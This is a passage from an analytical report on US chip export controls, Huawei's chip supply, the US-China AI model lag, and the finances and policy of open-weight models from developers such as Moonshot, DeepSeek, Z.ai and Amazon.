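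Manufacturing is one limit, because Huawei's supplier, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits in a single exposure. It uses older machines and repeats the exposure, which costs more and spoils more chips. For a while Huawei also got dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, TSMC made more than two million Ascend dies for an intermediary without knowing they were for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C chip uses two dies. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then added checks on chip manufacturers' customers, and the November 2026 rule tightened those checks.

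Memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that China's leading memory maker, CXMT, could produce about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so this would supply about 250,000 chips. To reach 600,000, Huawei would have to use foreign memory it stockpiled before the December 2024 rule or find other suppliers.

The largest Chinese site is still small by American standards. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest data centre.

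Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of them. The chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, compared with the 40% typical of Nvidia chips. Z.ai announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. Switching from Nvidia can be difficult, though. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems. It still used Ascend for serving. Huawei's cloud service had offered R1 on Ascend chips since February 2025.

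Serving is easier to move to domestic chips than training is, because each copy of a model needs fewer chips and a failure interrupts only some requests. A training run may need thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Using domestic chips for serving still helps training by freeing Nvidia chips for it.

### Would the gap be smaller without the controls?

Chinese developers have repeatedly complained of a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge to less training compute. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as suggesting that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

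AI companies ration their services when demand exceeds supply, which can happen to any successful company whether or not export controls limit its access to chips. In China, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for several weeks in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity, and Z.ai limited sales of its coding subscription in January 2026. American labs also ration their services. Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits in 2025, although export controls did not prevent it from buying Nvidia chips.

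Without export controls, the compute gap would be narrower but still wide, because Chinese developers also have less money to spend. Five large technology companies together spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026, according to ABC News. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, had planned to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years.

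Without export controls, Chinese developers might have had two to three times as much computing power. That factor is a guess, and smuggling and renting make it smaller. The extra compute would have shortened their lag by three to five months at the rate AI progressed before reasoning models. At today's faster rate, it would shorten the lag by about one and a half to two months, if each tenfold increase in compute still adds 5.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

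Opponents of the controls argue that the chip shortage forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. DeepSeek's methods for training on the H800's slow links fit this account. But closed labs can adopt those methods too, and Chinese developers would have had good reasons to save money even without the controls.

The case is stronger for chips than for models. Huang argues in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the restrictions may give Huawei and its rival Cambricon a guaranteed market, which subsidies never could. Such a market pays for better chips and gives programmers a reason to write software for them. Both claims deserve some caution because Huang's company, Nvidia, would profit from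 looser rules and Castellano writes for investors.

Beijing's decision to hold back the H200 partly supports their point, because it shows a government willing to give up good foreign chips to build a domestic industry. But it also weakens the case for selling China more chips, since looser American rules won't keep China dependent on Nvidia if Beijing blocks the chips anyway. The domestic industry may eventually make the controls irrelevant, but Huawei's estimated output so far replaces only part of what China can't buy.

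### What the US-China lag can and can't show

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. American companies made every model at the frontier in that time.

The series differs from the open-weight lags because it includes closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and leaves out American open-weight models. Meta's Llama models kept the open-weight lag short in 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind. Epoch also calculated its open-weight average of about three and a half months differently.

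Both sides can cite the seven-month gap. Those who think the controls have failed point out that China hasn't fallen steadily further behind. Supporters answer that China hasn't caught up either, despite a large pool of engineers and the chance to copy. The series doesn't show which side is right, because it begins after the first rule and so includes no years without controls. It also includes no country comparable to China that could buy chips without restriction.

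The rules also changed too often to treat them as a single experiment. For much of 2023, Chinese companies could buy the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed, and they rented and smuggled newer chips afterwards. If the estimates of Nanos and colleagues are right, a steady lag may show only that leaky controls had little effect, and would not show what tight controls could do.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. When the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag meant a difference of 3.5 points. At today's rate of 14 points a year, the same lag means a difference of 8 points.

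Short stretches of the data are no more reliable. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December 2025, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all scored about 145, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. The H20 restriction of April 2025 had too little time to cause that widening, and Kimi K3 cut the lag again the following summer.

### How long a rule takes to reach the models

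An export ban doesn't remove chips that a developer already owns, and chips stay useful for several years. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after BIS's 2023 rule ended sales of the H800s used to train it, and released R1 a month later. Both models were trained on chips bought under the previous rule, so they are poor evidence of the 2023 rule's effect.

A ban mainly slows growth in computing power, so its effect builds up as rivals expand. If Chinese developers could get no more chips while American labs quadrupled their computing power in a year, a tenfold deficit would become fortyfold. That would add nearly seven months to the lag at the older rate of progress, or about three months at the newer one. In practice, domestic chips would replace some of the missing supply, so the effect would be smaller.

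The November 2026 rule will also take time to affect the gap. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Operators that ignore the deadline risk losing future supplies, although Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about existing data centres legally contestable. Epoch AI assumes a large training run takes about three months, and post-training and testing follow. A developer that lost its rented chips in February would probably release its first affected model in the second half of 2027.

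Models released before then will depend mostly on chips that developers already have or can still rent. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because of the controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. Beijing could ease the shortage much sooner by letting in the H200s stored in Hong Kong.

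## Who pays for open-weight models, and will they keep coming?

Investors and companies that earn their money elsewhere, for example from cloud computing or chips, pay for most of the leading open-weight models. Developers will probably go on publishing weights a few months behind the closed frontier, since capital is still plentiful and most of them have little income to lose. But they are attaching more conditions to their releases, and the Chinese government could stop the best ones.

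### Why American open-weight models are further behind

The best open-weight model is Chinese, even though the United States has the advantage in chips. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024. The United States has gained many more chips since then, but Meta stopped publishing its best models. In February, Lambert (2026) noted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that all the open-weight models people had discussed over the past year came from China, whereas earlier ones had nearly always been Llama models.

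Amazon is also new to this kind of work. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon set up the team behind Ergo only 11 months before the release and that Ergo is the team's first model. Amazon owns a huge number of chips but rents much of that capacity to customers, including Anthropic.

The distance between Ergo and K3.1 Pro depends on the test. These scores, in percent, come from Amazon:

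| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (also private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 65.2 |

Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but loses to it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data, but it drew them from its own businesses, so they may favor Ergo. In practice, the gap between the two models could be less than three months. Meta's and Nvidia's open-weight models are much further behind.

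The American labs with the strongest models could publish them tomorrow and take the open-weight lead. They don't, because they live from selling access. Roughly, a company gains from publishing a model if

new users, staff, investment and sales of other products > lost sales of access

Anthropic has an enormous amount of revenue to lose by releasing its weights. In August, Cloutier and colleagues put its annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at more than $65 billion. Moonshot's run rate had passed $300 million in mid-June, with over 70% of it from selling access to developers, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*. If free weights had cost Moonshot half of those sales, it would have lost about $105 million a year. In July, after Kimi K3 came out, investors gave the company $3.5 billion, at least $1.5 billion more than it had first sought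 (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026)). A closed K3 would have impressed investors too, so the open release doesn't explain all of that funding, but the figures show how little a small developer risks by releasing its weights.

### What a company gets for a free model

A little-known developer first needs users, and releasing its model's weights can attract them. Many American companies wouldn't send customer data to a Chinese firm's servers, but some will download its model and run it themselves. Airbnb does this with customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The weakness of this strategy is that Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing.

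Reputation helps labs raise money and attract staff. Lambert argues that Chinese labs need to be seen keeping up with the frontier because fundraising and adoption depend on it. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing earned the company respect and attracted talent, and that its real protection was what its staff had learned.

For cloud companies, a free model is a way to sell computing. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* compares this with Android, which Google gave away to gain commercial power elsewhere. Alibaba can rent servers to people who want to run Qwen. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon has gone further and designed Ergo together with a new chip, Trainium3SR. Anyone can host Ergo, but the fast mode that Millward describes runs only on Amazon's hardware. It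 generates 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 otherwise.

Nvidia has a similar interest in Nemotron. Artzi (2026) suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that the company gains when many firms train and run models, because none of them is then strong enough to design its own chips. (Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, whose owner designs its own chips.) A free model can also hurt a rival that charges for its own, and a company like Nvidia loses no model sales by releasing one.

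The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, stresses the benefits within China, where cheap models spread AI through factories and robotics, and their use there yields data that American labs would find hard to collect.

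How much the state pays is unclear. The House committees describe state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Artzi also finds industrial policy likely but thinks outsiders probably can't tell how independent the labs are. The commercial motives would be enough to explain most of the releases, since Meta published its best models in 2023 and 2024 without any such policy. State money matters more for how long a company can operate at a loss.

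### Companies that changed their minds

Meta became more cautious about open weights in about a year. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That July, while Meta was spending heavily to hire staff for a new laboratory, Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The company now publishes Muse Spark Open but keeps the newer Muse Wonder closed.

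Alibaba has published the weights of dozens of Qwen models but kept some of its largest closed, including Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September. A customer can start with a free Qwen model and then rent a larger, closed one from Alibaba's cloud.

OpenAI and Google do something similar. OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, the larger with about 120 billion parameters, and Google publishes the small Gemma models. Lambert calls Gemma 4 "a wild success". These releases compete with other developers' small models but not with OpenAI's and Google's own main products.

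Other companies have become more open. Baidu, once committed to closed models, has since published some of its weights, according to Policy Circle. Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed, and Mzekandaba reports that customers had asked Amazon for an open-weight model from an American provider. Mozilla noted in September that a major American lab had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks.

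In most of these changes, companies released weights when they were behind or wanted to sell something else, and stopped when they thought they could charge for the model. If that pattern holds, a Chinese lab that caught up with Anthropic would have a good reason to stop publishing its weights. Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.4 could be an early example, although the company gives safety as its reason.

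### Losses and the investors who cover them

Of the four best-known Chinese start-ups, only Z.ai and MiniMax publish accounts. The figures below for January to June 2026 come mainly from Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) and 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). The figure for MiniMax's loss comes from Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026). Yuan amounts are converted at about 6.8 to the dollar.

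| Developer | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Net loss, first half of 2026 | Latest annual run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $141 million | $307 million | $1.6 billion (August) |
| MiniMax | $117 million | $358 million | over $800 million (August) |
| Moonshot | unpublished | unpublished | over $300 million (mid-June) |
| DeepSeek | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |

Both listed companies have losses far larger than their revenue, but they are growing very fast. Z.ai's summer run rate of $1.6 billion a year works out to about $133 million a month, almost as much as its revenue for the whole first half of the year.

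Publishing weights hasn't stopped Z.ai from selling access. Revenue from its online service grew 28-fold in a year and now makes up 86.5% of the total. Its older business of installing models on customers' own machines shrank by more than half. Free downloads may have contributed, since customers with competent engineers can now install the models themselves.

Z.ai does not yet earn enough to pay for its own research. In the first half of 2026, it made a gross profit of 252 million yuan, or 26% of revenue, and spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development (杨 (2026), in *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*). If revenue continued at August's pace with the same margin, half a year's gross profit would cover about two-thirds of that spending. But the spending is growing too, by a third over the past year.

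The margin may not improve much either. Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, told 北京商报 that selling access brings back the economics of cloud computing, where costs rise with use, unlike the costs of an ordinary app.

Moonshot and DeepSeek depend on private investors. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May, from backers including the state-owned operator China Mobile, and has since filed confidentially for a Hong Kong share sale that could raise another $3 billion. A July funding round valued the company at $35 billion. It is also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of what they would earn from hosting Kimi. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) points out that investors are funding the company even though open-weight AI loses money.

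DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in June, taking about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion (Li 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion from Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The two rounds total about $23 billion, which is a little over four months of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate.

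In June, Lambert predicted in Interconnects that Chinese open-weight labs would run into funding difficulties, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that their models would suffer three to nine months later. Neither has happened so far. The prediction could still come true, because these companies have raised money on the promise of growth. A weak share sale by Moonshot would be an early sign, and by Lambert's timing it would affect models during 2027.

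### How much of the market do open-weight models have?

Open-weight models are now very popular on the OpenRouter marketplace. DeepSeek overtook Google there in weekly text requests on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Mozilla estimates that DeepSeek's requests had grown 12.6-fold in a year and Google's threefold. Demand is also large at the host Fireworks, which processes 40 trillion tokens a day.

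Neither source covers the whole market. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so they probably care more about price than most. A company with a contract for Claude or ChatGPT has no reason to go through OpenRouter. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which surveys businesses, estimated that open-source models made up only 11% of their language-model use in late 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, and its figure predates Kimi K3, but those two facts don't easily explain such a large difference from OpenRouter.

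OpenRouter's data also omits some use of open-weight models. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers it rents, to answer guests and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and this use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data or Alibaba's sales figures. DoorDash told investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Surveys record this kind of use but don't measure its volume. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. A developer who tries a small model once a month counts the same as one who runs agents all day. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production.

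Shares of tokens and shares of money differ a great deal. If open-weight models have a share *s* of all tokens and cost a fraction *p* of the closed price, then

open-weight share of spending = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + 1 − *s*)

If open-weight models processed 70% of tokens at a quarter of the price of closed models, they would get 37% of the spending. At a tenth of the price, they would get 19%. For the frontier, share of spending matters more than share of tokens because revenue pays for the next model. Anthropic's revenue run rate in August was about 24 times the sum of the latest figures for Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, though Moonshot's figure predates K3.

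### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Anthropic replaces its models before or soon after anyone matches them, so customers are always choosing between the best current closed model and the best current open-weight one. The lead is worth something only as long as customers can tell the difference and care about it. If they instead paid for a model only until an open-weight one matched it, Anthropic's August rate of about $5.4 billion a month would make a three-month lead worth $16 billion per model and a seven-month lead $38 billion. The choice of benchmark index alone would change that value by billions.

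Some evidence suggests that they do care, or at least that low prices don't easily win them over. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models had about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although open models reached around 90% of their performance and cost 87% less. They estimated that better-informed choices could save customers some $25 billion a year. A study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that a model with a 10% lower price had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use.

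Both studies show only correlations. Expensive models also tend to be better, which hides part of the effect of price. A benchmark score of 90% may mean little to a customer if the other 10% includes the tasks they need most. Open-weight models have since taken over much of OpenRouter's traffic, so the preference for closed models either was weaker than it looked in 2025 or depended on a quality gap that has narrowed.

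Buyers also pay for things other than intelligence, such as the security certification and data storage guarantees that usually come with closed services. Mozilla lists these among closed services' remaining advantages. On expert office work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Fable's tokens cost over three times as much, so whether the lead justifies the price depends on how valuable the work is.

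In an Interconnects essay from early 2026, Lambert argues that people who rely on coding agents will always pay for the best one. He would pay $2,000 a month himself. For a programmer who costs $100 an hour, an agent at that price breaks even if it saves 20 hours a month, and a rival that saves five fewer hours would have to cost $500 less to break even. Lambert adds that closed labs design the model, the tools around it and the serving system together, whereas an open-weight developer has to make a model that works in many set-ups.

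He expects open-weight models to win the repetitive work. A company that sorts support tickets needs a model good enough for that one job. Once it has one, it rarely switches, and it gains nothing from a smarter model that costs more. In the June post he extends this to business software generally, expecting closed models to keep the work in which a person constantly brings new problems and open-weight models to take over automated background tasks. He thinks the open-weight market could eventually be worth more than OpenAI and Anthropic together, but with the profits spread thinly over many companies.

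The companies in the House investigation fit this division fairly well. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used Chinese models for customer assistance, taking inventory and coding projects. Coding fits less well, since Lambert expects the premium to hold there and one of the three companies makes Cursor, a popular coding tool.

The opposing argument is that every task has a level of ability beyond which a better model adds nothing. As open-weight models improve, they pass that level on more tasks, and the price of those tasks falls towards the cost of serving the models. Closed labs must then fund ever larger training runs with revenue from a shrinking set of very hard problems. Cloutier and colleagues describe this fear of "commoditisation" as widespread among investors, but are less pessimistic about closed labs themselves.

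Artzi argues that if open-weight developers learn much of what they know from closed models, they are "hitchhiking" on the closed labs' spending. If low prices left those labs short of money, open-weight developers would lose the best models they learn from, and the gap would close partly because the frontier had slowed down. Lambert expects the closed labs to defend themselves by giving outside developers later access to their best models, or by offering those models only in their own products, which would also make copying harder.

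Revenue so far supports Lambert, but only weakly. Anthropic added most of its $65 billion after launching Claude Code in May 2025, in a period when several open-weight models passed older versions of Claude. But Cloutier and colleagues think that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, and that open-weight models capable of the same coding jobs as Claude arrived only in the summer of 2026. Serious competition had barely begun to test the premium when they published the revenue figure. Anthropic has since cut the price of its best model, which could be a first response to competition or reflect cheaper serving.

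Lambert's division into two markets seems the more likely outcome for the next year or two, because new models keep making new kinds of work possible. It would become less likely if ordinary users stopped noticing the difference between model generations.

### Washington's options

In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November, House committees asked whether American firms have to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap Chinese ones. They concluded that there was no American open-weight alternative at a competitive price and performance. They compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

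Eleven days later Amazon released Ergo. It costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's cloud, well below the price of K3.1 Pro. Ergo resolves the complaint about price and part of the complaint about performance. Lambert had predicted in June that American open-weight models would slowly regain ground from early 2027.

The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight ones. The exclusion would mainly affect demand, because Moonshot could still publish weights and American companies outside those areas could still download them. But if Microsoft, Amazon and Google decided that hosting Kimi was too politically risky, Moonshot would lose a promising source of income from its free models, which could indirectly affect supply.

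A general ban on powerful open weights looks unlikely for now. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restrictions in July 2024 and proposed monitoring instead. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* notes that both countries' official AI plans now call for open models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Lambert thinks a ban couldn't work because training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with deploying one widely, so another country would eventually do it, and the model would reach American users with less oversight.

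A ban would therefore be incomplete, but it could still have an effect, since few organisations outside the United States and China have trained anything close to the frontier. A serious incident could also change the politics. The House committees cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool built on a DeepSeek model.

The European Union's AI Act excuses developers of freely licensed models from some paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Kimi K3 probably exceeds that threshold, with an estimated 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra duties for such models are mostly testing, reporting and security, and don't forbid publishing the weights.

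### Removing dangerous skills before release

Developers may avoid stricter rules by making their open-weight models less dangerous. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%, failing twice as often. The released version is still far better at this than K3, which solved 33.3%.

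These cuts can apply only to the later stages of training, because K3.1 Pro starts from the pretrained K3. Anyone can download K3 and, with enough computing power and the right data, try to add what Moonshot left out. That is harder than removing a model's refusals, which the House committees say costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Filtering the data before pretraining may be harder to undo. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute left material about biological threats out of a small model's pretraining data, and the model withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on such material. Material about hacking is probably harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

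One developer's restraint also achieves little if a rival doesn't join in. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose weights are also public, solves 85.7% of the same tasks, more than the trimmed K3.1 Pro does.

If such trimming became common, open-weight models would fall further behind in cybersecurity by their developers' choice, while keeping up in other areas. The models would also be less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to attack.

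### Beijing's decision

The largest risk to the supply of open-weight models may be a change of policy in China, though the government officially supports them for now. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that the day after Moonshot launched K3, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Free models are also useful in diplomacy. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* compares them to loans from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, except that poorer countries already have the benefit of the models.

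In the same speech, Xi called for better measures against "loss of control". Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so officials must have found DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

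A tiered system, with free release for most models and required approval for the strongest, would serve both of Beijing's aims. Foreign developers would keep using Chinese models, and the government could still hold back any model it thought dangerous or too valuable to share. If it held back the strongest, open-weight models would fall further behind the closed frontier, even if Chinese labs kept pace in private. American developers would then have the best open-weight models, and by Raschka's measure Ergo would put open-weight models about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three.
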